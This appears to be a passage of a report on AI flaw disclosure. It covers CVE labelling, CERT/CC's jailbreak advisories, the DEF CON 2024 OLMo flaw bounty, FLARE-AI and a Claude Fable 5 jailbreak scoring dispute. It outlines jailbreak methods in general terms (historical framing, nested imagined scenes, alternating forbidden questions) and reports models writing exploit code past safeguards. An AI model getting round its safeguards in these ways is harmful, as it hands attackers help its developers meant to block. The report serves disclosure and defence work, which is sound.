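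The 32 records under CWE-1427 are a poor measure of how many prompt injections have CVE IDs. According to the entry's guidance, a different label may be right for jailbreaks and for injections that arrive through outside material such as an email. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general category for injection, so a security team searching CWE-1427 for known prompt injections would miss it. The two Copilot flaws of August 2025 are under CWE-77, command injection. One of the 32 records is for a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i that lets a user gain administrator rights. Its description does not mention a language model, and the label is probably a mistake.

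## CERT/CC's public advisories on jailbreaks

A jailbreak without a CVE ID can still have a public advisory. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes vulnerability reports to suppliers and publishes vulnerability notes, each with its own VU number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), who worked at CERT/CC, explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that some notes describe problems outside the scope of CVE. In 2025 CERT/CC published two notes on jailbreaks of chat assistants, using its template for ordinary software.

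### Time Bandit

In November 2024 the researcher Dave Kuszmar discovered a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit. The user sets the conversation in a historical period, then gradually moves it towards a forbidden subject. Kuszmar had trouble reporting it. According to heise online's article *ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports, and he also approached US authorities. SC Media reports that he turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

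CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its note, VU#733789, 45 days later. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes the technique in general terms and reports that CERT/CC reproduced it several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt for violating its usage policies, but still answered it. CERT/CC had therefore independently confirmed the jailbreak, though the note does not give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded.

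The impact field covers instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the mass production of phishing emails and malware. It has no information on whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate or would help anyone more than a web search.

Under "Solution", CERT/CC writes that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability and quotes a spokesperson thanking the finder and saying the company is always working to make its models more robust. CERT/CC does not explain what OpenAI changed or when. Further down, it lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it has received no statement from the company. CERT/CC evidently got the quote some other way, so a status of "Unknown" does not mean that a supplier stayed silent or did nothing.

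CERT/CC revised the record in July 2026, but the text still describes only ChatGPT-4o and includes no information on whether OpenAI's later models resist the technique.

### Two jailbreaks and eight suppliers

The second note, VU#667211, appeared on 25 April 2025 and covers two jailbreaks. Kuszmar reported one, called Inception, in which the user asks the model to imagine a scene, and then a second scene inside it where the model's restrictions do not apply. Jacob Liddle reported the other, in which the user asks the model how it should not reply to a request and then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists the products of eight suppliers as affected by Inception, and all but Meta's as affected by Liddle's. Almost the same wording worked on all the affected products.

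The note also has an entry for each supplier that CERT/CC notified. These entries do not always match the text.

| Supplier | Affected, according to the text | Notified in 2025 | Status field |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Both jailbreaks | 6 March | Inception: "Not Affected"; Liddle's: "Unknown" |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Both | 6 March | "Unknown" for both |
| Meta | Inception only | 18 March | "Unknown" for both |
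| X | Both | 8 April | "Unknown" for both |
| Microsoft | Both | No entry | No entry |

The only supplier statement, dated 27 March, is in DeepSeek's entry. Kuszmar's example had apparently included what looked like the model's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

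DeepSeek therefore did not deny that the jailbreak worked. For ordinary software, "Not Affected" means that the product does not contain the flaw, but here it probably means that DeepSeek did not regard a jailbreak as a flaw that belongs in a vulnerability note. Someone who checks only the status field would conclude that DeepSeek's model resisted Inception.

CERT/CC also publishes its notes in a standard format that security software can read. In the machine-readable version of this note, the only product entry is "DeepSeek Products", with the status "known not affected". Software that searches this version for affected products will find none, although the note's text lists eight. The file includes a warning that it mainly identifies suppliers, not specific products, and that it supports only the statuses "affected" and "not affected".

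According to the one-sentence solution field, various affected vendors have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The field does not name these vendors or give a model version, date of change or test result. In six of the seven entries below it, CERT/CC reports having received no statement.

The note describes the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but adds that the risk is greater because they work on so many systems. Its record in the CERT/CC database has no CVSS score or CVE ID.

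### What the notes achieved

Kuszmar had found a flaw but could not get the supplier's attention. CERT/CC gave him a way to reach the supplier. Both notes credit the finders by name, although the April note misspells Kuszmar's. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that many suppliers offer no official way to report jailbreaks.

VU#667211 also gave the two jailbreaks a public number and a single description that anyone could refer to. The Hacker News (2025), for example, published a report based on the note within about a week.

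CERT/CC's most useful contribution may have been telling competitors about a weakness they shared. A jailbreak can still work on other suppliers' models after one supplier has fixed it. In the week of the Time Bandit note, SecurityWeek reported that jailbreaks in which the model plays an evil character, already fixed in ChatGPT, still worked on new models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. CERT/CC notified five competitors of the April jailbreaks on the same day, seven weeks before publication. Meta had 38 days' notice and X only 17, and the note does not show whether CERT/CC notified Microsoft.

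CERT/CC has long coordinated the response to flaws that several suppliers share. In ordinary software, these flaws usually come from shared code or a shared standard. In October 2026, for instance, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* added a note on inconsistencies in how Go, OpenSSL, Apple and three others implement one standard for digital certificates. Each supplier's programmers can check their code against that standard. But no standard specifies which requests a language model must refuse or in what wording, and CERT/CC did not identify a component common to the eight suppliers. The models may share the weakness because their developers trained them on similar text and taught them to refuse in similar ways. If so, each supplier has to find its own remedy, which does not protect the others' users.

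### What a defender could not do

An administrator could fix the Apache flaw by looking up the server's version number, installing 2.4.51 and checking the number again, but a company running a customer service assistant on one of the listed models in May 2025 had no such procedure.

An organization using a language model could not tell from the advisory whether its model was affected, because names such as "Claude" and "Gemini" each cover several models. It also could not tell whether its supplier was among those that had changed their services. If it ran a downloaded model from DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral, a change to the supplier's service would not have affected its copy.

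The company could not repeat CERT/CC's test either, because the notes do not include the prompts. It could write its own prompts from the general description, but if they failed, the reason might be the supplier's fix, a poor imitation of the technique or chance. A scanner such as garak would need the actual prompts too.

CERT/CC had good reason to leave out the prompts, since anyone could have pasted them into eight chat assistants. Advisories on ordinary software can also omit the attack, but they remain more useful without it because administrators can check a version number instead of attacking their own systems. When a hosted model has no visible version, the only direct test is to send it the prompts.

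A note could still report more without helping attackers, such as the date of each supplier's change and how often the jailbreak worked before and after it. Customers could then see which suppliers had reduced the problem and by how much, though the figures would go out of date as the models changed. Researchers already publish such figures. In 2024, for example, Palo Alto Networks tested a jailbreak called Deceptive Delight on eight models and reported an average success rate of 65%.

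### The note on gradient-trained classifiers

Five years earlier, in March 2020, CERT/CC had published a note, VU#425163, on a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. An attacker can alter an input slightly so that such a classifier mislabels it, as Counterfit's attack on the husky classifier tried to do, and can choose the wrong label. CERT/CC gives three examples: a speech recogniser that transcribes a recording as whatever the attacker wants, a face recogniser fooled by special glasses, and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on the road.

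This note lists no product or supplier, and CERT/CC notified nobody, because it considered the flaw to be in the algorithm itself. An attack can take from seconds to weeks of computing time. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated inputs to the training data, and surrounding the model with other protections. It warned that adversarial training makes attacks harder but not impossible, and that some other proposed defences fail once the attacker knows about them.

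The 2020 note gives defenders more to do than the 2025 notes. Developers can follow its advice on training and test their own classifiers with the three free attack libraries it lists. Microsoft later included one of these, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, in Counterfit. The 2025 notes identify the products but leave all the work to the suppliers and do not explain what the suppliers did. Most users of a chat assistant cannot retrain it or see how it works.

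Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the note, used it to work out what would happen if such flaws had CVE IDs. They tried to score it with CVSS. An attack could work over a network, with no special conditions, account or action by a victim, and the damage could spread from the classifier to the car that contains it. They rated the damage to integrity as high, and the damage to availability too, because the car might crash. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the formula gives

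1.08 × (3.89 + 5.76) ≈ 10.4

which CVSS caps at 10, the maximum. They thought this was probably unreasonable. CVSS asks for a reasonable worst case, and it is hard to say what that is for an algorithm with so many uses. The published note shows a score of 0, but only because all the ratings behind it are blank.

CERT/CC's analysts disagreed about whether the flaw was a vulnerability. Several preferred to call it a weakness, meaning a general type of mistake that can lead to particular vulnerabilities. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier is responsible for fixing it, and attackers can reach some classifiers much more easily than others. Many organisations also require their staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, which was impossible here. Spring and colleagues doubted that a simple scan, such as one by Nessus, would find the affected systems. They feared that administrators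 might learn which systems were vulnerable but be unable to do anything about it.

They expected a note about one particular model to be more useful. Their example was a T-shirt with a pattern that stops two well-known image models from recognising the wearer as a person. Someone who uses one of these models to watch a building could require staff to wear a uniform, or could switch to infrared cameras. A pattern that fools infrared cameras would have to work by heat and would be much harder to make.

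The jailbreak notes fall between these two cases. They name products, which are more specific than an algorithm, but not the model versions or how people use the products. The April note therefore has no advice for a school that gives pupils a chat assistant or for a company that has connected one to its email, although the two face quite different risks.

### Jailbreak notes since 2025

CERT/CC has probably published few further notes on jailbreaks, if any. None of the 60 titles sampled from its database, dated from mid-December 2025 to mid-October 2026, mentions a jailbreak. It still publishes notes on AI products, but mostly about faults in ordinary code. In July 2026, for example, it listed a flaw in how SGLang, a program for running models, loads pickle data. In September, it published a note about a widely used Hugging Face library that saved code from the internet to the user's disk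 before asking for consent.

CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (January 2026) concerns The Librarian, an AI assistant that manages its users' email, calendars and documents. The note traces the vulnerabilities to three of the assistant's internal tools and names them, so the programmers know which code to repair even though the product contains a language model.

Other organisations also publish records of jailbreaks. 0DIN (2026), which sells a scanner built partly from bug bounty reports, published one in February 2026 for a jailbreak that works on ten models from five suppliers. The record lists each model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, so a customer can at least check whether a particular model is on it. It also rates the severity as low, credits the finder and dates the disclosure to July 2025, seven months before publication.

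AI Frontiers proposes a central clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, assess them, tell every affected supplier and agree on a publication date with the finder. CERT/CC did much of this in the spring of 2025. CERT/CC can also receive reports through FLARE-AI, a newer reporting system for AI flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

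## From vulnerability reports to flaw reports: DEF CON 2024 and FLARE-AI

CERT/CC wrote its jailbreak notes on a template for software vulnerabilities, and the notes did not include how often the jailbreaks worked. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed a separate reporting process for machine learning models, called coordinated flaw disclosure. Sven Cattell belonged to AI Village, a group that organises AI events at the hacking conference DEF CON, and Ghosh and Kaffee worked at Hugging Face. The process still begins with a report to the supplier, but the finder reports a flaw instead of a vulnerability. A flaw is unexpected model behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model.

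### Measuring a model against its documentation

The usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out failures such as bias, which can harm people without any attacker. It also suits programs that should never fail better than programs expected to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data. But a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth acting on. Some outputs are also so unacceptable to the developer that a report of a single one is worth acting on.

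To tell these cases apart, the developer has to state in advance what the model should do. Cattell and colleagues would put this in the model card, a document that many developers already publish to describe a model's uses and limits. The intent section should include measurable targets where possible. For a malware detector, these might be a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for every customer with more than 100 devices. The scope section lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. A developer who releases a language model without protections might declare prompt injections out of scope. The card should cover the whole system, because a separate filter may block hate speech that the model itself can produce.

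Such a card would supply the written policy that garak's developers considered necessary before anyone could call an output a failure. However, a developer could avoid most reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues found Meta's card for Llama 2 extensive but Mistral's too sparse for their process. They therefore suggest a "common use" clause, under which flaws in a particular use become reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never mentioned that use. They don't specify how many people are enough.

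The supplier could reject a report because the behaviour is out of scope or because the finder's sample is biased. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could review the supplier's confidential data without making it public. For accepted reports, the supplier would keep the prompts and rerun them on later versions, since a flaw fixed in one version may return in the next.

### The bounty at DEF CON

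AI Village tried out much of this in Las Vegas in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with a safeguard classifier called WildGuard. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes acted as the supplier and judged the reports. These judges also wrote the paper, so it gives their view of the event.

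At the 2023 event, participants had looked for single examples of bad behaviour. In 2024, AI Village ran what it described as a modified CVE process, with independent experts to settle disputes. Participants received OLMo's model card and won a bounty if they showed that the card needed to change. The organisers made this easier than it would be with a commercial product by deliberately keeping the card short and filling it with claims they knew OLMo could not meet.

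AI Village's *Rubric* compares its grading scheme to "a crude CVSS score". The judges graded whether published tests already covered the behaviour, whether the report showed a violation of the card, and whether the evidence was sound. A good report might receive the grades C:U/S:V/E:A, which stand for "consistency unknown" (no published test covers the behaviour), "significance: violation" and "evidence adequate". The grades are written like the abbreviations that accompany a CVSS score, but they describe how new and well supported a finding is, not how severe.

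### Evidence of a failure rate

Participants had to show that OLMo failed more often than its model card suggested, or in a way that the card should have mentioned. A single harmful reply was usually not enough. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only 100 tries on average to find a failure.

Dustin Farley, who was used to reporting flaws in websites, had to ask the judges what a model card was. Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, reproduces their feedback on one of his first reports. They wanted to know the failure rate on the card, *X*, the rate he had observed, *Y*, and the relative increase:

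(*Y* − *X*) / *X*

He later showed that altering the text of malicious requests lowered OLMo's refusal rate from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. The failure rate rose from 10% to between 28% and 34%, a relative increase of 180% to 240%. The panel added the finding to the card.

The original 90% may still have been right, because Farley had altered the requests. Even with unaltered requests, an average can hide lower refusal rates on some subjects. Suppose one subject accounts for a tenth of harmful requests, and a model refuses 86% of those and 96% of the rest. The overall rate is 95%, as the model's card promises, but anyone who tests only that subject will measure 86%. Another participant, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, asks in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* whether a refusal rate of 90% for toxic questions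 about left-handed people would justify changing a card that promises 95%. The rubric has no rule for this. Someone who tests enough small groups will also find one with a low rate by chance.

After the first day, participants needed at least 20 different prompts for a full bounty. Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each for one report, and the judges still asked for more. He came to think a solid case took at least 100 prompts. The event's servers recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not report only the failures. Spot checks showed that the data in several reports did not support their arguments.

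The judges also changed the bounties after the first day, when they had received many single-prompt jailbreaks. They offered $500, ten times the original bounty, for a report that led to a change in the card, and $50 for a single prompt that produced a violation. After regrading all the reports, they paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then excluded jailbreaks from that tier because participants could mass-produce them.

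Farley won two bounties of $500, seven of $50 and a $1,000 prize for his body of work. His total of $2,350 was nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small bounties. They recommend keeping a tier of small bounties but limiting it.

### A flaw without an attacker

Most participants tried to get past WildGuard, although the organisers had suggested other approaches. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* proposed testing risky uses such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive. It also proposed looking for groups of people that existing tests don't cover, such as the Māori.

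The CSET author also began with a jailbreak, but then realised that the aim was "to approach the model card adversarially". The card did not mention legal advice, so the author asked OLMo for the kind of help a lawyer might want. One prompt asked for a summary of a nonexistent Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and OLMo described the bill's purpose and gave it a number. The first version of the report had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. The final version won the prize for the best single report. The panel also added a warning to the card that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and cannot replace a professional.

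This would be an odd case for a CVE ID because nobody had broken into anything, but a lawyer who trusted the summary could have been harmed. McGregor and colleagues cite two real incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents containing case law that a chatbot had made up.

The remedy changed only the documentation. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes such incidents much less likely among responsible users, but it can only help people who read it. Ai2 had already advised against legal use in another document, which the participants had not seen, so the winning report exposed a gap in the event's model card more than a danger unknown to Ai2.

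McGregor and colleagues compare two ways of writing a model card, which resemble the denylists and allowlists of file scanners. Suppliers usually present a model as suitable for almost anything and add warnings as problems emerge. They could instead list the uses they have tested and treat all others as unsupported. The second method more accurately reflects what the supplier knows, but a supplier could use it to dismiss reports about everyday uses of the model. The common-use clause is meant to prevent this. DEF CON was a poor test of the clause because OLMo's card claimed to cover all common uses from the start.

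### Problems with the judging

McGregor and colleagues compared judging each report to a small peer review. To save time, the judges did quick checks first and returned most reports at that stage, usually because the flaw was not significant enough. The event still depended on a help desk where participants could discuss their reports with judges and volunteers. The paper does not describe any formal appeals, so the trial is little evidence of how well an independent panel would settle disputes.

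The organisers had prepared the event in three months and had to combine several existing tools. None of these let participants label OLMo's replies by hand as, say, safe or unsafe. The automatic scorers "proved more confusing than useful". McGregor and colleagues considered hand labelling the most valuable feature to add.

While processing the reports, the judges discovered a fault in their setup. When WildGuard flagged something, instead of sending a fixed refusal, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. OLMo did not always follow the instruction, which made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way of seeing this. A flaw reported in such a system may lie in the model, the filter or the connection between them, and the finder often cannot tell which.

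The judges also had to decide which replies were harmful, which could depend on why the user was asking or on the laws and customs of the user's country. For some reports they consulted legal experts or looked up whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. According to CSET, the judges had trouble grading replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so from the second day they accepted only reports in English. That made the work manageable but excluded attacks that rely on switching languages, including the CSET author's first successful one.

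### What AI companies accept

Ai2 had invited and paid for the reports, but many companies have no way to receive such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no disclosure channel at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

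Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones, typically model suppliers, explain which AI reports they accept. Another 115 have a policy that does not mention AI reports, and 103 either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. A policy that does not mention AI reports may still allow them, but the finder has to guess whether it does.

Companies that do mention AI in their policies are more likely to cover failures that resemble ordinary security problems. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, is in scope in 90% of cases and prompt injection in 71%. Harmful output is in scope in 45%, jailbreaks in 27% and hallucination (false statements by a model) in 17%. These percentages are rough because they cover at most the 48 companies that mention AI. Most of the public incidents the team linked to these companies concerned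 harmful or false content, which the policies are least likely to cover. Most of these companies would probably have treated OLMo's invented bill as out of scope.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

After DEF CON, some of the same people worked on a common reporting system. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected supplier. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website launched on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of this. Ghosh co-led its development, and Sean McGregor, lead author of the DEF CON paper, contributed.

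*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compares 12 existing reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, and nine offered a way to make a report public. The table shows five of the 12, with FLARE-AI for comparison. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and the AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm.

| System | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Shares reports with others | Way to publish |
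|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 7 | 19 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | No |

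Most of the 12 asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open text field. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that this was not enough. A Claude user, for example, may be using any of several versions and modes, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. CERT/CC's jailbreak notes also lacked these details.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Nearly all the organisations were North American or European. Security researchers among the experts tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail.

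### What a FLARE-AI report contains

The form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow.

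FLARE-AI defines a flaw as anything that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so the definition no longer depends on a model card. When the user selects a product, the form displays the supplier's relevant policies. This definition lets people report flaws even when a developer has published a poor model card or none, though they are more likely to disagree about what an implicit policy forbids.

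Users of the form must identify the system, classify and describe the flaw, and state its impact. Instructions for reproducing the flaw and statistical evidence are optional. Longpre and colleagues print an example report, about copying part of a model's parameters, that lists the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" and gives no rate. A user can therefore submit a single-prompt jailbreak that the DEF CON judges would have returned. The designers wanted to make reporting easier, but this leaves more checking to the organisations that receive the reports.

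A garak scan log could supply some of the missing evidence, but the finder would still need to check the hits and explain which policy the model violated.

### Delivery so far

FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file and can convert it to the formats of several databases and coordinators. As described in the paper, the user then chooses recipients from dozens of suppliers, agencies and databases, and the system sends the report to all of them. This could save a good deal of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

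At launch, though, the website was a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download, so finders still had to send the report themselves.

CERT/CC is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports enter VINCE, which CERT/CC already uses to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities. Specialists review each report and contact the affected suppliers if they think it warranted. They can also look for the same weakness in other companies' products and issue CVE IDs or vulnerability notes. This gives a finder like Dave Kuszmar, who struggled to report Time Bandit, a more obvious place to start. But it does not settle which flaws deserve a CVE ID, and suppliers can still respond as vaguely as they did in 2025.

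No figures on FLARE-AI's use seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The website does not store reports centrally, which protects users but makes its use harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports and the speed of handling them.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned in an interview for *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that flaw-reporting systems may receive a flood of reports, many of them not serious. The 200 reports at DEF CON kept a panel of specialists and several volunteers busy for two days. A public form for every general-purpose AI system could attract far more, and the people filling it in would have no help desk to ask.

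### Who gets to see a report

AI Village planned to publish every report, appeal, prompt and reply soon after the event. Ai2 could accept this more easily than most companies because it already develops OLMo in the open. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that publication helps users and companies that build on a model avoid its flaws, but also helps attackers exploit them before the developer has dealt with them. In ordinary software, a patch usually resolves this conflict, but when a fix is only partial, it is harder to say when publication becomes safe.

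One compromise is to report a flaw to the developer and publish after a fixed deadline. Researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal training data told OpenAI privately, then waited 90 days before publishing. Cattell and colleagues treat this as a good example of cooperation. But a deadline only works if researchers are free to publish, and they may fear legal action, so Longpre and colleagues consider protection for good-faith research essential.

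Keeping reports private can also prevent other suppliers from learning about flaws in their own models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same weakness, and they suspect that competition discourages it. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the finder choose the recipients. The website does not keep the reports, also because a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers.

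The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) publishes cases that users submit and classifies them under security, ethics and performance. The survey found no process at AVID for passing reports to suppliers, and Cattell and colleagues note that suppliers have no formal way to reply. AVID is therefore better suited to recording known failures than to getting new ones fixed. FLARE-AI can convert its reports to AVID's format, so a finder could alert the supplier first and add the case to the public record later.

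FLARE-AI also competes with other new schemes, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE guidelines. In June, three members of the US House of Representatives announced a bill that would require the standards agency NIST to develop standards for flaw reports and maintain a central database. According to Knight, FLARE-AI's leaders expect such a database to help users compare the safety of different systems. For that comparison, the database would have to include the failure rates that the DEF CON judges asked for, because a simple count of reports would make the most widely used systems look the least safe.

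## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak: scoring severity and fixing a model without a patch

In June 2026 a report of one jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest AI models open to the public. Its developer, Anthropic, and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that borrows from CVSS. The company brought the model back by adding a classifier, a different kind of repair from a software patch.

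### From release to redeployment

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

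At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order that restricts who may receive a sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. The government had never used these powers against an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

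On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company, citing "significant progress" in their talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic disputed the order from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence". It had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic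 argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers could hardly release new models.

The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. In its statement, Anthropic did not mention any earlier request to do so, though its complaint about verbal evidence implies that the two sides had already talked.

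Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

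Its own rules for Fable 5 make the exploit code harder to dismiss. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power plant. The classifiers should always block it.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Professionals do this work every day, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic can tell who is asking.
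- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can find. The classifiers block much of this as a precaution.
- Benign use, such as debugging or fixing known vulnerabilities. The classifiers should allow it.

Finding the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report was low-risk by this standard, but writing exploits is on the high-risk list. Anthropic still classed the whole jailbreak as minor because other models could do the same. An official who asked whether the safeguards had blocked what they were meant to block could reasonably have disagreed.

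Anthropic also stressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. Both claims can be true because a jailbreak can work throughout a long task and still cover only some kinds of request.

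Counting jailbreaks would not have measured their severity. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested automated attacks with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. Hundreds of attacks on Fable 5 were confirmed as successful, but that count does not show whether any of them would have helped an attacker more than a web search.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

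In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four measures:

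1. Capability gain: how far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including scanners, exploit frameworks and other public models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts and could do severe damage. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts.
2. Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores 0.
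3. Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack. A technique that works with one prompt scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

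The assessor adds the scores and looks up the level in a table. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if no quick remedy exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

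Because the scores are added together, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help but is known to only one trusted researcher may get the same total as one that gives less help but has spread widely online. A developer would still have to look at the separate scores, because the first jailbreak needs a quiet repair and the second an urgent one.

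By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak had a capability gain of zero or close to it, which would put it at CJS-0 or not far above. The scale thus lets a low capability gain keep a jailbreak's rating low regardless of other factors, and Anthropic had based its case against the government on that same lack of gain. Capability gain is a sensible criterion, since taking a model offline protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from another. But it covers only whether a jailbreak adds to attackers' abilities, and officials may also want to know whether a developer's safeguards work as promised.

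### How CJS differs from CVSS

| CJS measure | Nearest measure in CVSS 3.1 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
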